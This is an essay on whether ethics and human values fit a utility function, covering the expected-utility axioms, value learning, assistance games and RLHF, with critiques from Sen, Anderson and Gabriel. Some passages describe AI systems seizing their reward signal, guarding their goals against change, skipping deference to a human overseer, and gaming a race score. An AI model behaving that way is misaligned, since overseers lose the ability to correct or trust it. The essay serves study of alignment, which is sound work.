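# Can Ethics and Human Values Be Modeled as a Utility Function? The Philosophical Objections and the Replies from AI Alignment

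## Utility functions and the four axioms behind them

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Economists use utility functions to model how people buy and save, and decision theorists use them to work out which choices are rational. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, have used them to model both what people want and how an ideal artificial agent would behave. Such an agent maximizes expected utility, meaning that it averages each option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest average.

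Many philosophers and some alignment researchers doubt that human values fit this model, and they doubt even more that ethics does. Their objections are easier to judge after looking at its parts separately. The core of the model is four assumptions about preferences and a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from them in the 1940s.

### From preferences to numbers

An agent weakly prefers one option to another when she considers it at least as good. If she also considers the second at least as good as the first, she is indifferent; otherwise, her preference is strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgment that explains choices, while a view popular among economists equates it with the choices themselves, or with the disposition to make them. The philosophers' view allows an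 agent to fail to rank two options, but the economists' view does not, because she always ends up doing something.

In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman uses a simple example to explain how preferences become numbers. A woman lists her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. She then numbers the rows, using any numbers that increase from bottom to top. Her numbering is an ordinal utility function, which records only the order of the options. For a finite set of options, such a numbering exists exactly when every option can be placed on a row and none has to go on two different rows.

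Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are not enough to guide a choice when the agent is unsure what will happen. R. A. Briggs gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The chance of rain is 0.6, and a walker would most like to stay dry without carrying an umbrella, then to stay dry with one, and least of all to get wet. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, the walker should take the umbrella, because taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, the walker should leave it, because taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. Both sets of scores rank the outcomes in the same order, but they lead to different choices.

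For expected utility to make sense, then, the gaps between the numbers must mean something, and not only their order. A utility function with meaningful gaps is a cardinal one. Given such a function u, an option L that leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ has the expected utility

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated options as lotteries, meaning prospects whose outcomes have known probabilities. They asked which preferences among lotteries would look as if they came from this formula, without assuming that people actually use it to evaluate options.

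### The four axioms

Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A graduate might have two job offers, one teaching near her parents and one abroad for more money. Under completeness, she must prefer one job or find them equally good, so she cannot find them incomparable. The axiom is easy to accept when the options are of one kind, such as investment portfolios, and harder when they differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to rank a world in which two more people learn to read against one in which two more people live to sixty.

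Transitivity is the axiom that whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a case in which an ordinary person might violate it. A coffee drinker has a sweet tooth but prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can between one and three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. No set of scores can match these preferences, because one lump would have to score higher than itself.

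Independence is the axiom that mixing two options with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and must choose between a tea machine and a coffee machine, each of which pours plain hot water one time in three. She should still prefer the tea machine, because the hot water is equally likely either way. Many people violate this seemingly obvious axiom in a pair of gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, and on reflection a good number of them see nothing wrong with their choices.

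Continuity is the axiom that no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed. Formally, if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, someone who crosses a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill she dropped accepts a tiny chance of death for ten dollars, although she might well refuse that trade if asked about it directly. Hausman describes a man who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow death by torture. By continuity, there is some probability, short of certainty, at which a lottery that pays $100 and otherwise ends in the torture is worth at least $10 to him. Hausman asks whether he would be irrational to refuse it. Anyone who thinks that some wrongs are unacceptable at any odds rejects continuity.

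### The theorem, with an example

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function over outcomes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. So an agent who breaks even one axiom has no utility function in this sense.

A tenant could end up in one of three homes, listed here from worst to best: the damp flat she lives in now, a small dry flat nearby, or a house with a garden. We assign the damp flat a utility of 0 and the house a utility of 1. To find the small flat's utility, we offer her a choice between having it for certain and a lottery that gives her the house with probability p and the damp flat otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is 0.95 and the small flat when p is 0.5. She finds the two equally good when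 p is 0.8, so the small flat has a utility of 0.8, the expected utility of that lottery (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0).

Now she can file one of two housing applications. Application X gives her a 50% chance of the small flat, and application Y gives her a 45% chance of the house. If the one she files fails, she stays where she is. X is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and Y is worth 0.45, so we would predict that she files Y, even though X gives her a better chance of getting out of the damp. If she had placed the small flat at 0.95, X would be worth 0.475 and we would predict that she files X.

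The prediction follows from the axioms without assuming that she likes averages. She finds the small flat exactly as good as an 80% chance of the house. By independence she can swap one for the other inside application X, which turns X into a 50% chance of an 80% chance of the house, or a 40% chance overall. This step also assumes that she cares about the final odds and not about how many draws it takes to reach them. She is then comparing a 40% chance of the house with a 45% chance of the same house, and she prefers the larger. The general proof uses the same steps. Continuity guarantees that every outcome has a lottery to match it, independence permits the swaps, and completeness and transitivity keep the results in a single order. Every option is therefore equivalent to some chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

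The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the damp flat gets 10 and the house 60, the small flat gets 50, X is worth 30, Y is worth 32.5, and the tenant still files Y. A utility function is unique only up to scale and zero point, meaning that multiplying all its values by a positive constant and then adding any constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. The relative sizes of gaps also stay the same, so on both scales the step from the damp flat to the small one is four times the step from the small one to the house. But whether one home counts as "twice as good" as another depends on where the zero is set.

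The theorem gives no basis for comparing utilities between people either, because it fixes each person's scale from that person's preferences alone. A second tenant might also place the small flat at 0.8 while caring far less about the outcome. Adding up utilities across a population requires further assumptions, and John Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare is the best-known attempt to supply them.

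### What the numbers leave out

The theorem does not imply that the tenant calculates expected utilities. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* gives the standard view that rational agents act as if they maximize expected utility but need not have the concept. Expected utility is a standard for judging the results of deliberation, whatever method the agent uses.

In the modern theory, as Hausman insists, a utility only marks where an option stands in someone's preferences and, with expected utility, how strongly she prefers it. It is not a feeling, although Jeremy Bentham and other early utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness, and the connotation has stuck. Nor is it another good that people seek alongside health or a faster internet connection. The tenant's 0.8 for the small flat summarizes her preferences, so it can't explain why she likes the flat. A person's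 utilities need not measure her own welfare either, since someone who would die to save his child can satisfy every axiom.

The preferences can also be awful. Even a sadist has a utility function if his preferences are consistent. Hausman gives the example of a man who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to one of carrots. On the formal theory, he is irrational only if this preference clashes with others he has, such as a preference for being healthy.

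It is harder to establish whether the function describes anything inside the agent. Briggs splits the usual argument for expected utility into three premises: the axioms are requirements of rationality; anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected utility maximizer; and anyone who can be represented that way really is one. Mathematics supports only the second premise. The third is doubtful because the same preferences also fit other descriptions, including some on which the agent does not maximize expected utility and has degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that such theorems neither explain what utilities are nor justify maximizing their expected value. The survey *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, by contrast, counts the theorems as the most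 compelling argument for maximizing expected utility, because they derive the principle from modest constraints on preference.

This disagreement depends partly on what one wants from the theorem. Lara Buchak, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), contrasts realists, for whom utility measures something such as strength of desire, with formalists, for whom it is a convenient way to write preferences down. A formalist who only wants to know which patterns of preference are rational can drop the last premise and argue about the axioms. But someone who infers that a system has a goal driving it because its choices fit a utility function needs that premise, and the theorem does not provide it.

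An outcome in this model has to include everything the agent cares about. Few people prefer coffee to beer as such; they prefer coffee at seven in the morning and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot day. Outcomes can therefore mention promises, motives, or who did what to whom, which makes the theory flexible but could also make it empty. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x does not violate transitivity if "x when the alternative was y" and "x when the alternative was z" count as different outcomes. John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. This keeps the axioms from becoming trivial, but it requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about, which the formal theory was supposed to do without.

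### Where the probabilities come from

The tenant was given the odds of each lottery, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has no given probability for the weather. Leonard Savage (1954) started from preferences among acts, which he treated as assignments of outcomes to possible states of the world, and derived both utilities and probabilities from these preferences. He inferred beliefs from bets, so someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks heads more likely. If an agent's preferences obey Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, along with a utility function unique up to scale and zero point. But the axioms require her to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, even absurd ones such as an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

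Richard Jeffrey (1965), whose theory rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, avoided the absurd acts by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions. The desirability of a proposition is then the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Jeffrey also replaces independence with a weaker condition. But preferences no longer determine a unique probability function, and one set of preferences may fit two functions that disagree about which of two events is more likely. Both theories keep completeness, transitivity and some form of continuity, so objections to these axioms still apply when the probabilities are subjective.

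### Four claims that often travel together

People arguing about utility functions often conflate four claims that each need their own evidence: that humans have utility functions, that rational agents must have them, that advanced AI systems will have them, and that ethics consists in maximizing one.

Whether humans have utility functions is an empirical question, and strictly speaking, they do not. Buchak notes that typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory, and Hausman reports that people in experiments systematically violate even the simpler axioms for choice without risk. Economists still use the model as an approximation, which may be adequate for predicting purchases but less so for inferring what someone values.

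The claim that rational agents must have utility functions is about how agents should choose, so human lapses do not refute it, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. Its support comes from the plausibility of each axiom and from the argument that agents who violate one can be exploited through a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them with something worse than they could have kept for free.

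The claim about AI is a forecast. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that alignment researchers have traditionally expected sufficiently advanced systems to comply with expected utility theory, while recognizing that people often do not. Because a norm of rationality does not by itself cause systems to follow it, the forecast needs some process, in training or in competition, that pushes them toward the axioms. Even then, it leaves open which utility function they would end up with.

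None of this implies that morality is a matter of maximizing. One can accept that a rational person's preferences fit some utility function and still hold that morality limits what she may do to satisfy them. Some philosophers, including Broome, take utilities to measure how good outcomes are, not how much someone prefers them. That is a further claim about goodness, and its defenders have to show that "better than" obeys the axioms.

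Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains no "ought". The Alignment Forum's *Expected utility* nevertheless credits them with a proof that a rational agent "ought to have preferences that maximize his total utility". That conclusion requires the further premise that every rational agent ought to satisfy the axioms, and the dispute is over that premise.

### Which axiom each objection denies

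Preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when a utility function can represent them, so anyone who rejects the function must also reject an axiom or dispute what the function is for. Philosophers who hold that some options are incommensurable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good, deny completeness. Many value pluralists, who think there are several basic values that do not reduce to one, also deny it, but a pluralist who ranks one value absolutely above another can keep completeness and give up continuity. Exceptionless prohibitions also conflict with continuity. If killing an innocent person is worse than any amount of anything else, then the slightest chance of doing so outweighs every ordinary benefit, and most acts carry some such chance.

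Other side constraints, moral limits on what an agent may do even to prevent more violations of the same limit, need not break any axiom. A defender of the model can include "I killed him" in the outcome and assign it a very low utility. The remaining dispute is whether this captures the constraint or only its verdicts. People who think it is reasonable to care about the overall spread of a gamble, and not just the average, deny independence.

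Transitivity has fewer opponents. Larry Temkin, the best known, argues that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Among three cars, speed might decide between the first and second, safety between the second and third, and beauty between the first and third. Particularists make a similar observation about moral reasons, that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it in another. They need not deny any of the four axioms, but they doubt that anyone could write down in advance the descriptions of outcomes to which the axioms would apply. Critics who say that preferences are a poor guide to values, or that a perfect maximizer would make a bad moral agent, can also accept the theorem.

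## How alignment research came to model values as utilities

Alignment researchers took the utility function from economics, and at first they applied it to machines more than to people. In a September 2007 conference talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro discussed AI systems that can rewrite their own software. He found it ironic that the ideal agent of economic theory is called *Homo economicus*, since it is a poor model of human behavior, and he expected it to describe self-improving AI much better.

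### A forecast about machines

Omohundro admitted that it is hard to argue from the axioms alone, because an AI system that developed in some complicated way might not obey them. He argued instead that a system with inconsistent preferences will waste, by its own standards, the space, time, matter and energy it needs to act. He described a bird that attacked its reflection in his car's bumper every day for a month, mistaking it for a rival. Evolution removes such flaws only in situations that actually arise, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving system, he argued, would look for its flaws before anything exposed them and keep removing them until it behaved like the economists' agent.

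In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on this design, whether its builders had started from neural networks or theorem provers. His main qualification was that a system would remove an irrationality only if doing so did not take too many resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he added that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change, unless these tendencies were explicitly counteracted.

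None of this determines what the utility function contains. Omohundro thought designers could still choose, and he ended the 2007 talk with a list of human values they might build in. He thus treated human values as possible content for a machine's utility function, but did not argue in either talk that they already had the form of one.

### Writing down what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who also argued that agents without a utility function can be exploited, stressed how hard it would be to specify the content of such a function, because human preferences are complex and fragile. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Luke Muehlhauser followed Yudkowsky and described the goal as an AI with a "stable, desirable utility function". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that this view was too pessimistic about what machines could learn, but he too was asking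 how to get the right function into the machine.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used a thought experiment to argue that moral goals are hard to specify. An all-powerful genie will enforce, literally and forever, whatever moral theory it receives. If told to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can have one intensely pleasant experience. If told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. These cases count against simple utility functions but not against complicated ones, and Muehlhauser and Helm did not claim that they did. In a note, they say that the future AI they have in mind has a utility function over states of affairs, unlike reinforcement learning agents, which learn to accumulate a numerical reward and might therefore seize control of the reward signal.

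They conceded a good deal more about people. Humans, they wrote, "don't act like they have consistent utility functions", since their choices depend on things like how the options are framed. They then suggested that each person might contain "something like a 'hidden' utility function". According to the neuroscience they drew on, the brain has several systems for valuing actions. One repeats whatever worked before, while another, which they call model-based, works out what an action would lead to. If we would endorse only the model-based system's valuations, interference from the other systems might explain our inconsistent behavior.

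This is a conjecture, and they presented it as one. It depends on the model-based system being more consistent than behavior, which they did not show, and greater consistency would still not be enough to satisfy all four axioms. They also report, in their survey of the evidence, that the brain usually encodes value relative to a changing reference point, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find a stable function there.

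Muehlhauser and Helm placed more hope in idealized values. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Such values might be consistent even though our present ones are not. But Muehlhauser and Helm listed as open questions how to extract a coherent set of values from the brain and how much different people's values would converge. So in 2012, these two advocates of the model treated a human utility function as something researchers might find or construct.

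Other researchers in machine ethics had tried to give machines duties or principles instead. Thomas Powers proposed a Kantian machine, and Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen worked with W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which are obligations, such as keeping promises, that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Others had programs learn ethical principles from particular cases. Muehlhauser and Helm objected that rules conflict and leave gaps, and that a very capable machine would get around them as a lawyer exploits loopholes. The loophole objection applies only to a machine that already has separate goals and sees the rules as obstacles to them. When they considered building the rules into the goals, they objected that words like "harm" are ambiguous, but a utility function that assigns a low number to harm has the same problem. They listed Ross's duties among the theories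 they had no space to examine.

### Learning the function instead

If human values are too complex to write down, a machine might learn them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, compares this to how children learn values, and cites Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" as one of the sources of the idea. In the passage that the Alignment Forum's *Value Learning* quotes, Dewey proposes giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on its interactions so far. The agent then picks the action with the highest average value across the pool. If h is the history of its interactions, the value of an action a is

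V(a) = P(U₁ | h) × U₁(a) + P(U₂ | h) × U₂(a) + …

Suppose a cleaning robot thinks it 70% likely that its owner mostly wants quiet and 30% likely that she mostly wants a clean floor, and it has a utility function for each case. Vacuuming scores −1 on the first function and +2 on the second, and waiting scores 0 on both. Vacuuming has an expected utility of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, so the robot waits. But if we double every value in the second function, which doesn't change the preferences it represents, the expected utility of vacuuming becomes 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = 0.5, and the robot vacuums. Dewey's proposal therefore needs a way to compare utility functions with each other, in addition to the assumption that one of them is right.

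Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in a 2000 paper, is one way to get from evidence about what people value to probabilities. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the system learns how to behave. The inverse method starts with observed behavior and works out which rewards would explain it. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, this assumes that a person's behavior approximately maximizes a sum of numerical rewards over time. If a commuter takes a route through the park that is five minutes longer, the algorithm infers that the park is worth at least five minutes to her, which is a mistake if she has never noticed the shorter street.

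Russell later built this idea into a general proposal for safe AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates its three principles: a robot's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one utility function that only the human knows.

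The uncertainty is meant to make the robot accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues showed this with a game in which the robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human who either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot could send an email on its owner's behalf and estimates a 60% chance that she would approve. A welcome email is worth 10, an unwelcome one −10, and no email 0. Sending it at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers and the owner always judges correctly, an unwelcome email never goes out, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

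The robot has less incentive to defer when it is more confident and the human is less reliable. Suppose it is 95% confident and knows that she makes the wrong call one time in five. Sending the email is now worth 9, and deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 7.5, so the robot sends it without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for their own version of the game. The robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human, but if her rationality is limited, it can do so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function.

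Assistance games drop the assumption that programmers know the right utility function, but in their standard form they still assume that there is one and that the human knows it. Muehlhauser and Helm had already cited evidence against the assumption that humans know their own utility function. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Few noticed the switch, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

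### How a single number enters training

Developers train today's language models with a simpler version of the same idea. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to a prompt and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

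To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how people err. Muehlhauser and Helm mention an early one, from Nielsen and Jensen (2004), who treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a "true" utility function. The most common version in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × EU(c)). When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option. With two answers A and B, scores r_A and r_B in place of expected utilities, and β set to 1, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

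P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 1 point more than B, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

The formula builds in some of what the axioms require. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap in score is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that raters will pick A over C 88% of the time. If they instead pick C over A 73% of the time, no set of scores fits the cycle. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the fitted scores don't show that there was a cycle. The way the data is collected imposes completeness, because a rater who finds two answers incomparable still has to pick one.

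The gap between two answers' scores also does not necessarily measure how much better people think one answer is. If 73 of 100 raters would always pick A and the other 27 would always pick B, the gap is about 1, even though every rater is certain. Pooling their choices makes their disagreement look like one person's uncertainty. A newer method, direct preference optimization, does not use a separate reward model, but it trains on the same kind of comparisons, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it among the methods that assume a reward or utility function.

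### Four theses, and a count of 94 papers

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the name "preferentist" to the outlook behind these methods, and divide it into four theses:

- Human behavior is well modeled as approximately maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and researchers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
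- An AI system aligned with one person should act so as to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system aligned with several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They describe this as a cluster of views, of which most approaches to alignment assume at least two, though one can hold some without the others. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would maximize expected utility but denied that people do. Under Russell's principles, a robot should satisfy human preferences, which it can learn only if human behavior reveals them. Developers who use RLHF with many raters combine the raters' preferences in practice, even if they have no view about how society should settle disagreements. The outlook also affects how researchers describe failure. They typically say that an AI that pursues the wrong goal has learned a different utility function from the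 one its designers intended.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common such assumptions are. They took four highly cited papers on training language models and other systems with human feedback, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. After discarding those that mention value alignment only in passing, they kept 94. Two members of the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as preferences or as principles.

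| What Smart and colleagues found | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Bases values on principles | 9% |
| Uses utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly | 87% |
| Does not say which group's values to follow | 91% |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The two readers agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper uses utility maximization and 86% of the time on preferences versus principles. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, so the reported 53% for "static" means little. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%.

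The choice of sample matters more, because papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are likely to use human feedback, and Smart and colleagues themselves call utility maximization an inherent part of RLHF. The 87% therefore describes one very influential branch of alignment research, and it reflects researchers' methods more than their beliefs about values. Some of the papers disclaim any such belief. One team that proposed training agents with learned rewards claimed that its approach was agnostic about ethical theories. The OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-3 to follow instructions wrote that they had aligned it to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

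## Preferences as a stand-in for values

Most of the papers that Smart and colleagues read use preferences in place of values and never describe what values are. Critics object that this gives a utility function the wrong input. Even if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms and the function represents them perfectly, it could still misrepresent what that person values.

### What a ranking leaves out

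A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that this holds whether a preference is understood as a disposition to choose, a liking or a judgment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. Ambition and social pressure can lead to the same choices, but the difference matters when circumstances change. If the cause was social pressure, the person may want to work less as soon as the pressure lifts, while an assistant that has inferred that they love their job will keep filling their calendar with work.

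A defender can reply that this describes the outcomes too coarsely, and that "long hours under pressure" and "long hours by choice" can have different utilities. But someone has to decide which differences to include, and there are infinitely many possible comparisons. To find out whether a person values integrity, a researcher must ask about particular trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, or keeping a promise under pressure. As Edelman and colleagues point out, only a researcher who already understands integrity would know to ask these questions. So the choice of questions already depends on a theory of value, even if the answers are preferences.

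Rankings also leave out the reasons behind people's preferences. One group may hold that free speech matters because it helps people find the truth, while another holds that dignity and safety justify limits on harmful speech. Each group can respond to the other's reasons. If a system stores only that the first group ranks free speech above content moderation and the second does the reverse, the dispute looks like a difference in taste.

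### Thick concepts and ways of valuing

Philosophers call an evaluative concept thin if it describes very little, as "good" and "preferable" do. A thick concept both evaluates and describes. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it, but also says that it hurt someone and that the speaker either meant it to or did not care. Honesty, beauty and health are also thick concepts. A utility is as thin as the preferences it represents, which is why the tenant's 0.8 did not show what she liked about the small flat.

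Applying a thick concept can take several steps. To judge whether an action was helpful, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and then whether the action brought her closer to it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with what the field already knows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think it is too simple to treat helpfulness as one more input to a reward function. Smart and colleagues found thick descriptions of values in 3% of alignment papers and thin ones in 66%. But their readers agreed with each other on this question only 53% of the time, so the exact shares are unreliable.

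When people agree on a thick word, they can also hide a disagreement about the value it names. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined open-ended data on people's preferences and found that people define even truthfulness, which looks uncontroversial, in varying and conflicting ways.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the more radical claim that goods differ in how we should value them, as well as in how much. We love friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools, and each attitude has its own standards for acting well on it. On this view, a man who would drop a friend for a slightly more amusing one values her in the wrong way, as he would a tool, and not just too little. A utility function could match Anderson's verdict by assigning a very low number to dropping a friend for a better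 one. But whoever assigns the number must already know that friendship excludes this kind of trade, and the man's own choices would not reveal it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, rather than looking them up in a finished list. Conversations with an AI system can be part of this process. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that a system aligned with a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. A system could also satisfy her expressed preferences by changing what she wants, and a measure of satisfaction alone would not detect this.

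Raters who compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are usually applying a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy as users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF in practice uses preferences as data to teach a model to approximate those standards. The difference between standards and enjoyment affects how developers should combine the ratings. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers makes sense if the aim is their immediate enjoyment, but less sense if the aim is to learn whether the model should do this. In that case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

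### Choosing against one's own interest

Amartya Sen made an older version of this complaint about his own field, economics, in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economic theory gave each person one preference ordering, which had to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarize her view of what should be done, and describe what she actually did. Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). He thought that a person with no use for distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

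His argument depends on separating self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). If hearing about torture makes you sick and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare is still involved. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment.

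When people act from commitment, their choices no longer show what is best for them. A nurse may stay all night with a dying patient although she would be better off at home. An assistant that assumes her choices show what benefits her will keep offering her night shifts. This doesn't contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because utilities need not measure welfare, and staying can be assigned as high a utility as we like. But we can't infer what is good for her from her preferences. Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which rank whole preference orderings. A person can then act on one ordering while thinking it would be morally better to have another.

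### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, sets out six things an AI system might be aligned with. He mainly considers the case of one person directing one system.

| Target | The system does | Gabriel's main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literal obedience can defeat my purpose, as King Midas found |
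| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something irrational, misinformed or harmful, and a fast system may have to act without my direction |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior shows I prefer | My behavior fits many reward functions, and I may want things that are bad for me or for others |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I could still want to harm myself or others |
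| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | Something can be in my interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it | People disagree about which values to use and who should choose them |

Following instructions literally has already caused problems on a small scale. An agent that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Gabriel agrees with researchers who want to close the gap between instructions and intentions, but he doubts that this is enough for alignment.

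His objections to revealed preferences are both technical and ethical. Many different reward functions can explain the same behavior, as the Boltzmann model from the previous section shows. Choice probabilities in that model depend only on the product β × EU(c), so if we allow β to be negative, we can reverse the sign of both β and the utilities without changing any prediction. The model then fits a shopper's apple purchases equally well whether she likes apples and usually gets what she likes, or hates apples and usually gets what she hates. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even favoring simpler explanations does not rule out hypotheses like the second. Behavior also reveals little about people's preferences in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

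Even if a system inferred people's preferences perfectly, the ethical objections would remain. People want things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or a wish to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people's lives, including their sexuality, and some want to see others suffer. People's preferences also adapt to what they can get. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that a person who has known only misfortune may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort. A system that satisfied both people's preferences would give the first person less because she is easier to satisfy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

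A system aligned with people's well-being would avoid helping them harm themselves. But this aim would not settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's, and it could permit wrongs. Gabriel thinks punishing an innocent scapegoat to avert violence could be wrong even if it served the collective interest. He therefore favors aligning systems with moral principles, which can leave people free to direct a system within limits. He does not need to show that moral facts exist, because in practice developers can only align a system with beliefs about value. The task is then to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles.

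Other critics of preferences find this target too loose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls Gabriel's definition of values vague and hard to put into practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a narrower target, the standards appropriate to a system's role. For example, a good assistant would respect its user's values without manipulating them and refuse to help her harm others.

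### Would better-informed preferences close the gap?

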